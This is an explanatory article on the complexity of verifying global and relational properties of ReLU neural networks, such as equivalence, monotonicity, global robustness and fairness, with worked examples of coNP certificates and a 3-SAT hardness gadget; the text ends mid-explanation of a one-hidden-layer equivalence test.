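# How hard it is to verify equivalence, monotonicity, global robustness and fairness of neural networks

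## What are global and relational properties, and what does it mean to classify their difficulty?

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that seeks mathematical proofs about how a trained neural network behaves. A proof can cover every input in a region, or every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs tried. Most of the field's work concerns local robustness, which requires that the network's classification of one chosen input, such as a particular photograph of a road sign, stay the same when that input is changed slightly.

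Many requirements apply to all of a network's inputs rather than to one chosen input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) cites regulation in credit scoring and insurance pricing that forbids a risk score from falling when a risk factor rises, whoever the applicant is. An engineer who compresses a model wants the small version to agree with the original on every input. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adaptive cruise control system, which should respond similarly to similar surroundings across its whole operating range.

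A property is global if it covers the whole input domain rather than the neighbourhood of one input. A property is relational if it compares two or more runs of one or more networks. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, can be used to compare the difficulty of verifying such properties with one another and with local robustness.

### ReLU networks and activation patterns

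A feedforward network passes numbers through layers of nodes in one direction. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the result, z. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the hidden nodes, those between input and output, compute max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. All weights and biases here are rational numbers, so each network has an exact, finite description.

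A network N with two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output is enough to illustrate most of what follows:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),  N(x) = h₁ + h₂.

On the input (0.8, 0.4) the two sums are 0.4 and 0.2. Both are positive, so N outputs 0.6. On the input (0.5, 0.2) the sums are 0.3 and −0.3, so the second node outputs zero and N outputs 0.3.

A hidden node is active on an input if its sum is positive, and inactive otherwise. The list of which nodes are active is the activation pattern of that input. Two nodes allow four patterns, and in this network all four occur:

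| h₁ | h₂ | Where | N(x) there |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2x₁ − 1 |
| active | inactive | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ |
| inactive | active | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| inactive | inactive | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 |

On the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the regions are the four triangles between the diagonals. Within each triangle, N is an affine function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A ReLU network of any depth is also affine within each of its regions. Once the pattern is known, every max(0, z) is either z or 0, so each layer is affine in the one before it and the whole network is affine in its inputs. Large networks are difficult to reason about because they can have so many pieces. A network with k hidden nodes allows up to 2ᵏ patterns, though some may match no input.

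### Properties of a single run

A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities (strict ones are allowed here). Input-output verification takes a network N, a polyhedron A of inputs and a polyhedron B of outputs, and poses the question whether

for all x in A: N(x) is in B.

Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, calls this the verification of an interval property. The opposite question, whether some permitted input leads to an output in a specified set, is called reachability. The example network satisfies a simple interval property, since its output lies between 0 and 1 whenever both inputs do. One can confirm this triangle by triangle from the table.

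Local robustness fixes an input x̄ and a distance ε, and requires that

for all x with ‖x − x̄‖∞ ≤ ε: the class of N(x) is the class of N(x̄).

Here ‖x − x̄‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the class of an input is the index of the largest output. Although the property compares the network's behavior on two inputs, x̄ is known in advance, so running the network on it once gives its class j. The property then becomes an input-output verification problem, where A is the box around x̄ and B is the set of outputs whose j-th entry is at least as large as every other.

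Suppose a lender approves an application when N(x) is at least 0.5, and take x̄ = (0.9, 0.5) with ε = 0.1. Everywhere in that box, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 are both at least 0.2, so both nodes stay active and N(x) = 2x₁ − 1, which is at least 0.6. Because one activation pattern covers the whole neighbourhood, a line of algebra proves robustness. A proof of a global property of the same network has to cover all four activation patterns.

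### Properties that compare runs or networks

Equivalence compares two networks on the same input:

for all x in A: N₁(x) = N₂(x).

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. If we double every weight and bias entering the hidden nodes of N and reduce both output weights to ½, the function stays the same because max(0, 2z) = 2·max(0, z).

The remaining examples compare two runs of one network. Read x₁ as an applicant's income, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, x₂ as a protected attribute coded 0 or 1, and N(x) as a credit score. Monotonicity in coordinate i requires that

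for all x, x′ in A that differ only in coordinate i, with xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ: N(x) ≤ N(x′).

The score is monotone in income because x₁ enters both hidden nodes with a positive weight and both nodes enter the output with a positive weight. It is not monotone in x₂, because N(0.5, 0) is 0.5 while N(0.5, 0.5) is 0. But no applicant has x₂ = 0.5. The only meaningful values of x₂ are 0 and 1, and the score equals x₁ at both. Whether a global property holds can therefore depend on how carefully one defines the domain A.

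Global robustness lets both inputs vary:

for all x, x′ in A with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε: |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ δ.

Fukuda and colleagues say the essential difference between this definition and that of local robustness is that both inputs, x and x′, are now variables, whereas local robustness fixes one input as the constant x̄. For the example network, δ = 2ε is enough. On each triangle, the absolute values of the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ add up to at most 2, so the outputs for two inputs at distance ε differ by at most 2ε.

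Fairness under a changed protected attribute uses a map ι that alters the attribute and leaves everything else in place, here ι(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 1 − x₂):

for all x in A with ι(x) in A: the class of N(x) is the class of N(ι(x)).

The example network satisfies this property because replacing x₂ by 1 − x₂ swaps the two hidden sums, so h₁ and h₂ exchange values and their total stays the same. The definition has only one free input, since x determines ι(x), but the network still has to be evaluated on both x and ι(x).

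These four properties are both global and relational, but a property can be one without the other. The statement that no input in the domain produces a score above 1 is global, but it concerns one run at a time. Researchers who study universal adversarial perturbations look for a single change that fools a network on a whole batch of given images. This relates several runs, but only for inputs near the given images, so it is not global. Computer scientists call conditions on several runs taken together hyperproperties. Tools commonly handle them by placing copies of the network side by side as one larger product network.

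### Decision problems, P, NP and coNP

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked of each instance in an infinite family. An instance of the equivalence problem, for example, consists of two networks and a domain. Its size is the number of bits needed to write it down. Wurm's 2024 paper measures a network by its number of nodes times the bit-length of its longest weight or bias, and adds the length of the linear inequalities that define the domain. The domain's infinitely many points do not add to the size.

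The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the instance size. One example is deciding whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution, which is the core of linear programming. The same 2024 paper shows that input-output verification, equivalence and local robustness (with distance measured as above) are all in P for networks whose nodes output their weighted sums without applying an activation function, so the difficulty comes from the ReLU nodes.

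NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs, called certificates. The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each joining three literals (variables or negated variables) by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause at once. Take

(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬b ∨ c ∨ d).

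Setting b and c to true and a and d to false satisfies all three clauses, which is quick to check. Finding such an assignment can be much harder, because the number of possible assignments grows from 16 with four variables to 2³⁰⁰ with 300.

coNP is the mirror image: "no" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. The question whether a formula is unsatisfiable belongs here, because one satisfying assignment refutes it. Nobody knows a form of short proof that works for every unsatisfiable formula. Verification properties have the same shape. A counterexample refutes "for all x", whereas confirming the statement seems to require going through all the cases. (Inputs are real numbers, which might take many bits to write down, so placing these properties in coNP needs a more careful certificate than the bare counterexample.)

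### Reductions and completeness

A polynomial-time reduction from one problem to another translates each instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer, in polynomial time. If unsatisfiability reduces to input-output verification, then a fast verifier would also give a fast test for unsatisfiability, so verification is at least as hard as unsatisfiability, up to the time the translation takes.

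In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof that single-run verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in that proof and extended the result to very simple networks, including some with one hidden layer and one output.

Their one-layer construction works as follows. Give the network one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables. For each clause C, let s_C be the sum of its literals' values, counting xᵢ for a plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. The network computes

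R(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ_C max(0, 1 − s_C).

Each absolute value takes two ReLU nodes, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), and each clause takes one, so a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m hidden nodes. The first sum is at most n/2, with equality only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum, which is subtracted from the first, is 0 only if every s_C is at least 1, which for 0/1 inputs means that the assignment satisfies every clause. So R reaches n/2 somewhere in the cube exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

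For the formula above, n/2 is 2 and the network has 11 hidden nodes. The input (0, 1, 1, 0), which encodes the satisfying assignment, gives R = 2. The input (0, 0, 0, 0) violates the first clause and gives R = 1. Setting every input to ½ does not encode a truth assignment, but it makes every s_C equal to 1.5, so the clause nodes detect no violation. The first sum excludes this input by dropping to 0. Hardness proofs for networks regularly need a way to exclude such inputs, because a network accepts all the real numbers between 0 (false) and 1 (true).

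The statement "R(x) < n/2 for every x in the cube" is an instance of input-output verification and is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so unsatisfiability reduces to verification.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. 3-SAT is NP-complete, unsatisfiability of such formulas is coNP-complete, and Wurm lists input-output verification of ReLU networks among the coNP-complete problems. Papers that call verification NP-complete usually mean the complementary problem of finding a violation. Either all complete problems for a class have fast algorithms or none does. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), counts tens of thousands of problems equivalent to satisfiability in this sense.

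### The second level of the hierarchy

Some questions mix "there is" with "for all". For example, given a formula with two groups of variables, u and v, is there a setting of u that makes the formula true for every setting of v? Checking a proposed u means solving a coNP problem, so u is no longer a quickly checkable certificate. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, and those that begin with "for all" and continue with "there is" make up Π₂ᵖ. Together they are the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whose first level consists of NP and coNP. Both second-level classes contain NP and coNP, and most complexity theorists expect them to be strictly larger, though nobody has proved it.

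A problem moves up the hierarchy when its definition switches between the two kinds of quantifier. Several "for all"s in a row count as one block. Wurm's 2026 paper uses a 1985 theorem by Sontag to derive an upper bound on the difficulty of a ReLU-network property from its quantifiers. Equivalence, monotonicity, global robustness and the above fairness condition each have a single "for all" block, as does local robustness. Adding a second free input therefore does not by itself move a property to a higher level.

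### What a worst-case result means for one network

A completeness theorem describes how the required work grows over a whole family of instances, not how hard it is to verify a single network. For any one network and property, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, even if we don't know which.

When verifying a property is coNP-complete, no algorithm can decide it correctly for every ReLU network in polynomial time unless P = NP. A general verifier will therefore sometimes run for very long or return "unknown", and a verifier that avoids both must restrict the networks it accepts.

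The condition "unless P = NP" is still needed because P ≠ NP remains unproven, though Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put its probability at 96%. Completeness also doesn't imply that running time must grow exponentially. Until October 2026, many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that 3-SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than every exponential function of that number, and OpenAI obtained a similar result at about the same time. This makes no difference to solving formulas today. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

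A particular network may be much easier to verify than the worst case. According to Sälzer and Lange, verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed bound, because one can solve a linear program for each activation pattern. That means 4 linear programs for the two-node example and up to 2,048 for the 11-node network built from the formula. With 300 nodes the method is infeasible in general, but nodes that cannot change state on the region being checked add no patterns. In the two-node example, neither node can change state in the box around (0.9, 0.5). Fortnow writes in *Computational Complexity* that P ≠ NP is compatible with satisfiability solvers that do well on the problems people care about. As a rough guide to practical limits, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes scaling beyond a few million neurons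 as a continuing challenge.

Even networks with a simple structure can be hard to verify. One hidden layer is enough to make verification hard, as the construction above shows. Sälzer and Lange show separately that verification remains hard when every weight and bias is one of three values: a fixed negative number, zero or a fixed positive number.

Complexity classes also don't capture some differences that matter a great deal in practice. Placing two copies of the 11-node network side by side to compare two runs only doubles the instance size, which does not by itself change the complexity class. But with 22 ReLU nodes, the maximum number of combined activation patterns rises from 2,048 to 4,194,304.

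## Why do these properties stay within coNP?

Equivalence, monotonicity, global robustness and fairness all belong to coNP because any violation has a short proof that can be checked quickly. To show this for all four, we combine the two runs being compared into a single run of a larger network, then describe the violation by a list of bits instead of by the inputs that cause it.

### The product network

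Two networks N₁ and N₂, placed side by side with no connections between them, form one network that maps (x, x′) to (N₁(x), N₂(x′)). For a property of a single network N, both halves are copies of N. If one half has fewer hidden layers than the other, extra ReLU nodes can carry its values forward unchanged, because z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z).

The product network accepts any two inputs, so each property needs linear conditions that tie x′ to x. A violation is a permitted pair whose outputs meet a further condition:

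| Property | Conditions on the inputs | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | x′ = x | some output of N₁(x) is larger or smaller than the same output of N₂(x′) |
| Monotonicity in coordinate i | xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, and x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every other j | N(x) > N(x′) |
| Global robustness | −ε ≤ xⱼ − x′ⱼ ≤ ε for every j | N(x) − N(x′) > δ |
| Fairness | x′ = ι(x) | N(x) and N(x′) have different classes |

For global robustness, one direction is enough, since swapping x and x′ gives the other. In the fairness row, we assume that ι is an affine map, such as the one that replaces x₂ by 1 − x₂. To express "different classes" as a short list of linear inequalities, we must first name the two classes. For example, if the first copy chooses class 1 and the second chooses class 3, the inequalities require output 1 to be the largest in the first copy and output 3 to be the largest in the second.

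Wurm's 2024 paper uses this doubled network for the local property that outputs stay within δ of N(x̄) for all inputs within ε of a fixed x̄. Additional equations set the first copy's input to x̄. Removing only those equations gives the construction for global robustness.

### The activation-pattern certificate

The obvious proof of a violation is the pair (x, x′), since we can check it by running the networks on it and comparing the outputs. But the time this takes depends on the number of digits in x and x′, which we have not yet bounded. A real number may have no finite description, and a rational one could need far more digits than the network's description. Sälzer and Lange found this gap in the 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues, which does not bound the size of the guessed input.

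Their repair, which Wurm's 2024 paper also uses, is to guess the activation pattern. The certificate consists of one bit for each hidden node of the product network, marking it active or inactive, and the index of the violated inequality (for fairness, the two classes). The checker then writes down a system of constraints whose unknowns are the inputs and the values of all the nodes:

- the conditions on x and x′, including those that define the domain;
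- for each node marked active, with weighted sum z and value y: z ≥ 0 and y = z;
- for each node marked inactive: z ≤ 0 and y = 0;
- the violated inequality.

These constraints are all linear, because each z is a weighted sum of unknowns with constant weights. If a violation exists, its inputs and node values solve the system for its activation pattern. Conversely, the node constraints force the unknowns in any solution to equal the values the network computes, so every solution contains a violation. (When z = 0, both markings give y = 0, so either can be used.) The property therefore fails exactly when some certificate gives a solvable system, and linear programming decides solvability in polynomial time.

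Linear programs normally use ≤ and ≥, but a violation such as N(x) > N(x′) is a strict inequality. The checker can replace it with N(x) ≥ N(x′) + t, require t ≤ 1, and maximise t. The strict system has a solution exactly when the maximum is positive. Sälzer and Lange give each node its own slack variable because they also allow activation functions with jumps, where it matters which side of the jump z is on.

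The argument also shows that counterexamples can be short. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose size is polynomial in the size of the program. Sälzer and Lange conclude that if some input leads to a specified output, then so does an input with polynomially many digits. A counterexample could therefore serve as the certificate, but the proof that it can be short uses the activation pattern.

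Many verifiers encode the same idea as a mixed-integer program, with a 0/1 variable in place of each guessed bit. Sälzer and Lange point out that this encoding needs a bound on every node's weighted sum, which in general exists only if the input domain is bounded. The certificate doesn't need these bounds, so it also covers properties stated over all real inputs.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, use an activation pattern as a certificate for another relational property, injectivity. A ReLU layer is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. To certify that a layer is not injective, they use the set of nodes active in one region of the input space. If the rank of those nodes' weight vectors is smaller than the input dimension, one can move in some direction within the region without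 changing the output. In the two-node example from the previous section, both nodes are inactive on an entire triangle, so the hidden layer sends every input there to (0, 0).

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer compresses a network with two hidden nodes by merging them into one. For an input x between 0 and 1, the original is

h₁ = max(0, x − 0.4),  h₂ = max(0, x − 0.6),  N₁(x) = h₁ + h₂,

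and the compressed version is

g = max(0, 2x − 1),  N₂(x) = g.

A test at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 finds no difference. The networks do differ, however, and one certificate for this marks h₁ as active and h₂ and g as inactive, and names N₁ > N₂ as the violation. The checker writes out:

| Part of the certificate | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Domain and tied inputs | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, x′ = x |
| h₁ active | x − 0.4 ≥ 0, h₁ = x − 0.4 |
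| h₂ inactive | x − 0.6 ≤ 0, h₂ = 0 |
| g inactive | 2x′ − 1 ≤ 0, g = 0 |
| N₁ > N₂ | h₁ + h₂ ≥ g + t, t ≤ 1 |

The node constraints restrict x to values between 0.4 and 0.5, where the last line becomes x − 0.4 ≥ t. The largest possible t is 0.1, at x = 0.5. Since this is positive, the checker accepts. The solution contains the counterexample x = 0.5, where N₁(0.5) = 0.1 and N₂(0.5) = 0.

A certificate that marks h₁ inactive and h₂ active fails because no x satisfies both x ≤ 0.4 and x ≥ 0.6. A certificate that marks all three nodes active also fails. That pattern is possible for x ≥ 0.6, but both networks compute 2x − 1 there, so the largest t is 0. A checker that treated N₁ ≥ N₂ as a violation would wrongly accept this second certificate.

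There are eight patterns and two directions in which the outputs can differ, so there are 16 certificates. Two pass: the one in the table and the one that also marks g as active, which covers x between 0.5 and 0.6. Either one refutes equivalence. If the networks were equivalent, all 16 would fail, and a verifier using only this method would have to try each one.

### Properties as formulas of real addition

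Wurm's 2026 paper derives the same upper bound from a general fact about logic. Formulas of real addition contain variables for real numbers, rational constants, addition, the signs = and <, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and quantifiers. A variable may be multiplied by a constant but not by another variable. In this language a ReLU node with weighted sum z and value y is the formula

(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0).

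Joining these formulas, one for each node, by "and" gives a formula G that holds exactly when the listed node values are the ones the network computes. The size of G is linear in the size of the network. The "or" in each node's formula covers both of that node's states, so G doesn't have to list the network's affine pieces, which can be exponentially many.

Let G now describe the product network, let A stand for the conditions on its inputs and B for the requirement on its outputs, and let y be the list of all node values. Each property in the table above then has the form

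for all x, x′, y: if A(x, x′) and G(x, x′, y), then B(y).

The node values y add variables but no alternation of quantifiers. Since the inputs determine y, we can write either "for all y that satisfy G" or "there is a y that satisfies G" without changing the meaning, so we choose the one that matches the quantifier already in use.

By Sontag's theorem, from *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985), deciding the truth of such sentences with k alternating blocks of quantifiers at the front is complete for the k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy. A single block of "for all" quantifiers therefore puts the problem in coNP. Wurm calls the combination of this theorem with the linear-size formula the uniform membership lemma, and notes that the activation-pattern certificate is its case k = 1. Properties with alternating blocks, such as the existence of one pixel patch that forces a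 chosen class on every image, get an upper bound higher in the hierarchy.

These properties concern infinitely many real numbers, but they fit into classes defined by finite certificates because a finite search is enough. Ferrante and Rackoff (1975) showed why in *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition*. Solving each equation and inequality in a quantifier-free formula for one variable x gives a finite list of thresholds, and the truth of the formula cannot change between two neighbouring thresholds. To decide whether some x satisfies the formula, one therefore needs to try only a very small value, a very large value, each threshold, and the midpoint of every pair of thresholds.

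For the networks N₁ and N₂, the thresholds are 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. The networks differ at the midpoints 0.45 and 0.55. Agreement on this finite list would have proved them equivalent, unlike agreement on the engineer's six test inputs.

Their full procedure handles any number of quantifiers, but it may need exponential space. When the number of quantifier blocks is fixed, Sontag's theorem gives a much smaller upper bound on the effort. In a related result, *Computing over the reals with addition and order* (Cucker and Koiran, 1994) shows that quantifying over real numbers is equivalent to quantifying over 0 and 1 in a model of computation with these operations. The activation pattern is an example, since it replaces an unknown real input with a string of bits.

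The lemma makes it easy to classify a new property. For example, non-interference, from Wurm's 2026 paper, requires that a network's output not depend on inputs designated as secret. Formally, N(x) = N(x′) for all x and x′ with the same public coordinates. This definition has one "for all" block and only linear conditions, so the property is in coNP.

Wurm makes the stronger claim in the introduction that a property lies at the level given by its quantifiers "and nowhere else". Taken literally, this is too strong, because equivalence of networks without activation functions has the same single block of quantifiers but is in P. The quantifiers give an upper bound, and a matching lower bound needs a separate reduction for each property.

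### What the argument needs

The activation functions must be piecewise linear with rational coefficients. These include ReLU, leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero) and step functions. Each node then contributes one case per linear piece. According to *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2023), reachability is NP-complete for every such activation function that is not linear. For non-linear polynomial activation functions, it is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP, and many researchers expect it to be larger.

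The conditions on inputs and outputs must also be linear, and their description must have polynomial size. The inequalities can be strict or non-strict, since real addition can express both.

Finally, the quantifiers must range over inputs, not weights. A fixed weight w is a constant coefficient in w·x, but if w is also a variable, w·x is a product of two variables, which real addition cannot express. The lemma therefore does not cover questions such as whether a small error in the stored weights could cause a failure.

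### Distance measures

The definition of global robustness uses a distance, and whether its constraints are linear depends on which distance we choose. If d = x − x′ is the difference between two inputs with n coordinates, the maximum norm gives linear constraints, because "the largest |dᵢ| is at most ε" is equivalent to the 2n inequalities −ε ≤ dᵢ ≤ ε for each i.

The sum norm, |d₁| + … + |dₙ|, is also piecewise linear, but writing the condition that it is at most ε without absolute values takes 2ⁿ inequalities, one for each choice of signs in ±d₁ ± … ± dₙ ≤ ε. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 2⁷⁸⁴ inequalities, which is too many to check. When a violation requires the sum to exceed a bound, Wurm's 2026 paper adds the signs of the dᵢ to the certificate, which leaves a single inequality to check. Wrong signs cannot produce a false violation, since they only make the signed sum smaller.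 Alternatively, the product network can compute the distance, using two extra ReLU nodes for each |dᵢ|. An upper or lower bound on the sum is then one linear inequality.

The Euclidean distance, the square root of d₁² + … + dₙ², is not piecewise linear, and the proof in Wurm's 2024 paper does not cover it. That paper suggested that using such norms raises the complexity from NP to ∃ℝ, which is presumably a large jump. In several important cases, though, a different argument shows that the property is still in coNP.

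Suppose first that the inputs are limited by Euclidean distance and the condition on the outputs is linear. Once the checker has the activation pattern, it can minimise d₁² + … + dₙ² over the pairs that satisfy the linear constraints and compare the result with ε². This is a convex quadratic program, which Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan (1980) proved can be solved in polynomial time in *The polynomial solvability of convex quadratic programming*. Additional linear programs check whether the strict output inequality can also hold. Global robustness of a single score therefore stays in coNP when we measure input changes by Euclidean distance.

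The task is different when a violation requires a Euclidean distance to be large. Wurm's 2026 paper treats this case for inversion resistance, which requires all permitted inputs with outputs in a given region to lie within δ of one another. A violation is a pair with d₁² + … + dₙ² > δ². Searching for one means maximising a convex function over a polyhedron, which is NP-hard in general, but the certificate can include the location of the maximum. If the function has an upper bound on the polyhedron, it reaches its maximum at a corner (after removing any directions in which the polyhedron contains whole lines), and corners have short rational coordinates. If it has no upper bound, the certificate gives a direction in which it grows without limit. The same reasoning covers Euclidean distances between outputs if the conditions on the inputs are linear. If the input and output distances are both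 Euclidean, neither argument is enough by itself, because the permitted pairs no longer form a polyhedron.

Wurm explains why a quadratic distance adds less complexity than unknown weights. When the weights are unknown, every connection involves a product, and a chain of nodes can multiply these products into polynomials of high degree. A quadratic distance adds only one convex constraint to an otherwise linear system, and no other constraint uses its squared terms.

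The corner argument works for every norm of the form (|d₁|ᵖ + … + |dₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p) where p is a fixed positive integer. For a fraction such as p = 3/2, checking the certificate means comparing sums of roots exactly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that. It is an open question whether inversion resistance is in coNP for such p.

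## How hard is it to decide whether two networks compute exactly the same function?

Deciding whether two networks compute exactly the same function is coNP-complete. It is in coNP because an activation pattern can certify that two networks differ. The proof of coNP-hardness translates a 3-SAT formula into a network that outputs 0 on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Checking whether this network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 therefore determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

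The network R from the first section does not quite work here. R reaches n/2 somewhere in the unit cube exactly when the formula is satisfiable, but it never exceeds n/2 there, so max(0, R(x) − n/2) is 0 on the whole cube whether or not the formula is satisfiable. Lowering the threshold helps only if R stays below the new threshold for every unsatisfiable formula. The argument for R also covers only inputs in the cube, whereas here the two networks must agree on all real inputs.

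### A network that counts satisfied clauses

Wurm's 2026 paper solves both problems with a CNF network, named after conjunctive normal form, the clause form in which 3-SAT formulas are written. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network has one input per variable, which can be any real number. The first hidden layer has four nodes for each variable a. The next layer combines their outputs into a value for the literal a and a value for ¬a:

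t_a = 2·max(0, x_a − ½) − 2·max(0, x_a − 1),
f_a = 2·max(0, ½ − x_a) − 2·max(0, −x_a).

The value t_a is 0 for x_a ≤ ½, then rises to 1 at x_a = 1 and stays there. The value f_a is 1 for x_a ≤ 0, then falls to 0 at x_a = ½ and stays there. So t_a and f_a are never both positive, and both are 0 at x_a = ½.

The second hidden layer has two nodes for each clause C. If u_C is the sum of the values of the clause's three literals, these nodes compute

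v_C = max(0, u_C) − max(0, u_C − 1),

which is u_C capped at 1. The network's output M(x) is the sum of v_C over all clauses.

On 0/1 inputs, M equals the number of satisfied clauses. Each literal then has value 1 if true and 0 if false, so u_C is at least 1 for a satisfied clause and 0 for a violated one.

M is never larger at a real input x than at the 0/1 input obtained by rounding each coordinate to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise. If the rounded assignment violates a clause containing a, then x_a is at most ½ and t_a = 0. If it violates a clause containing ¬a, then x_a is above ½ and f_a = 0. All three literals of a violated clause therefore have value 0 at x, and the clause contributes nothing to M(x). Every other clause contributes at most 1, so M(x) is at most the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies.

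Finally, M is 0 when every input is ½, because all literal values are then 0.

### The violation gadget

The comparison with rounded inputs provides the gap that R lacked. If the formula is satisfiable, M reaches m. If it is unsatisfiable, every 0/1 assignment violates at least one clause, so M is at most m − 1 on all real inputs. One more node turns this gap into the difference between zero and non-zero:

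G(x) = max(0, M(x) − (m − 1)).

The violation gadget is a ReLU network G, built from a Boolean formula in time linear in the formula's length. If the formula is unsatisfiable, G is 0 everywhere. If the formula is satisfiable, G is 1 at each satisfying assignment and 0 at the all-½ input. G is therefore equivalent to the zero network exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so exact equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete.

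Wurm's 2024 paper had already proved this with a longer proof that used a deeper network and went via global robustness. With the new gadget, the proof takes two lines. The gadget also shows that deciding whether a network is constant is coNP-hard, because G is constant if the formula is unsatisfiable and takes both values 0 and 1 otherwise. A network is constant exactly when it satisfies non-interference with every input secret, so non-interference is coNP-complete as well.

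Conversely, a program that decides equivalence can also decide non-interference. N₁ and N₂ are copies of the network being tested. Both receive the public inputs and two versions of the secret inputs, but N₁ reads only the first version and N₂ only the second. N₁ and N₂ are equivalent exactly when the secret inputs have no effect on the network's output.

Ignoring small differences between outputs does not make the problem easy, because G reaches 1 whenever it is not zero everywhere. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this version of the problem, called ε-equivalence, is also coNP-complete.

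### The gadget on two small formulas

Clauses with two literals keep the numbers small, and the construction works for them in the same way. The formula

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b)

has one satisfying assignment, in which a and b are both true. Adding the clause (¬a ∨ ¬b) makes it unsatisfiable. The gadget subtracts 2 from M for the three-clause formula and 3 for the four-clause formula.

| Input (x_a, x_b) | Non-zero literal values | M, three clauses | G, three clauses | M, four clauses | G, four clauses |
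|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | t_a = 1, t_b = 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.7) | t_a = 0.8, t_b = 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | t_a = 0.6, f_b = 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, −2) | t_a = 1, f_b = 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At (0.9, 0.7), for example, the clause (a ∨ b) has sum 1.2, which the network caps at 1. The clauses (¬a ∨ b) and (a ∨ ¬b) contribute 0.4 and 0.8. The total is 2.2, so G is 0.2 for the three-clause formula. Inputs outside the unit square produce no new values. The input (3, −2), for instance, gives the same values as (1, 0).

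The gadget also shows why random testing can miss a difference. G is positive only at inputs that round to a satisfying assignment. For the three-clause formula, G is positive on the triangle where x_a + x_b is more than 1.5, which is an eighth of the unit square. For a formula with 100 variables and a single satisfying assignment, G is positive on at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the unit cube. Testing G at random points would almost certainly find only zeros, even though G reaches 1.

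### One hidden layer: an efficient test

G has three hidden layers: one for literals, one for clauses and one for the final maximum. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that equivalence is in P for networks with one hidden layer, but already coNP-complete for two and for every larger fixed number.

To test two networks with one hidden layer, place them side by side and subtract their outputs. The result is again a network with one hidden layer,

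D(x) = B + Σᵢ aᵢ·max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

and the two networks are equivalent exactly when D is 0 everywhere. (With several outputs, repeat the test for each.) A node with wᵢ = 0 outputs a constant, which we can add to B. The output of every other node has a kink, a sudden change of slope, along the hyperplane wᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0. In one dimension this hyperplane is a point, and in two dimensions it is a line.

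The algorithm first groups the nodes by hyperplane. Two nodes share a hyperplane exactly when the weights and bias of one are a non-zero multiple of those of the other, which is easy to check.

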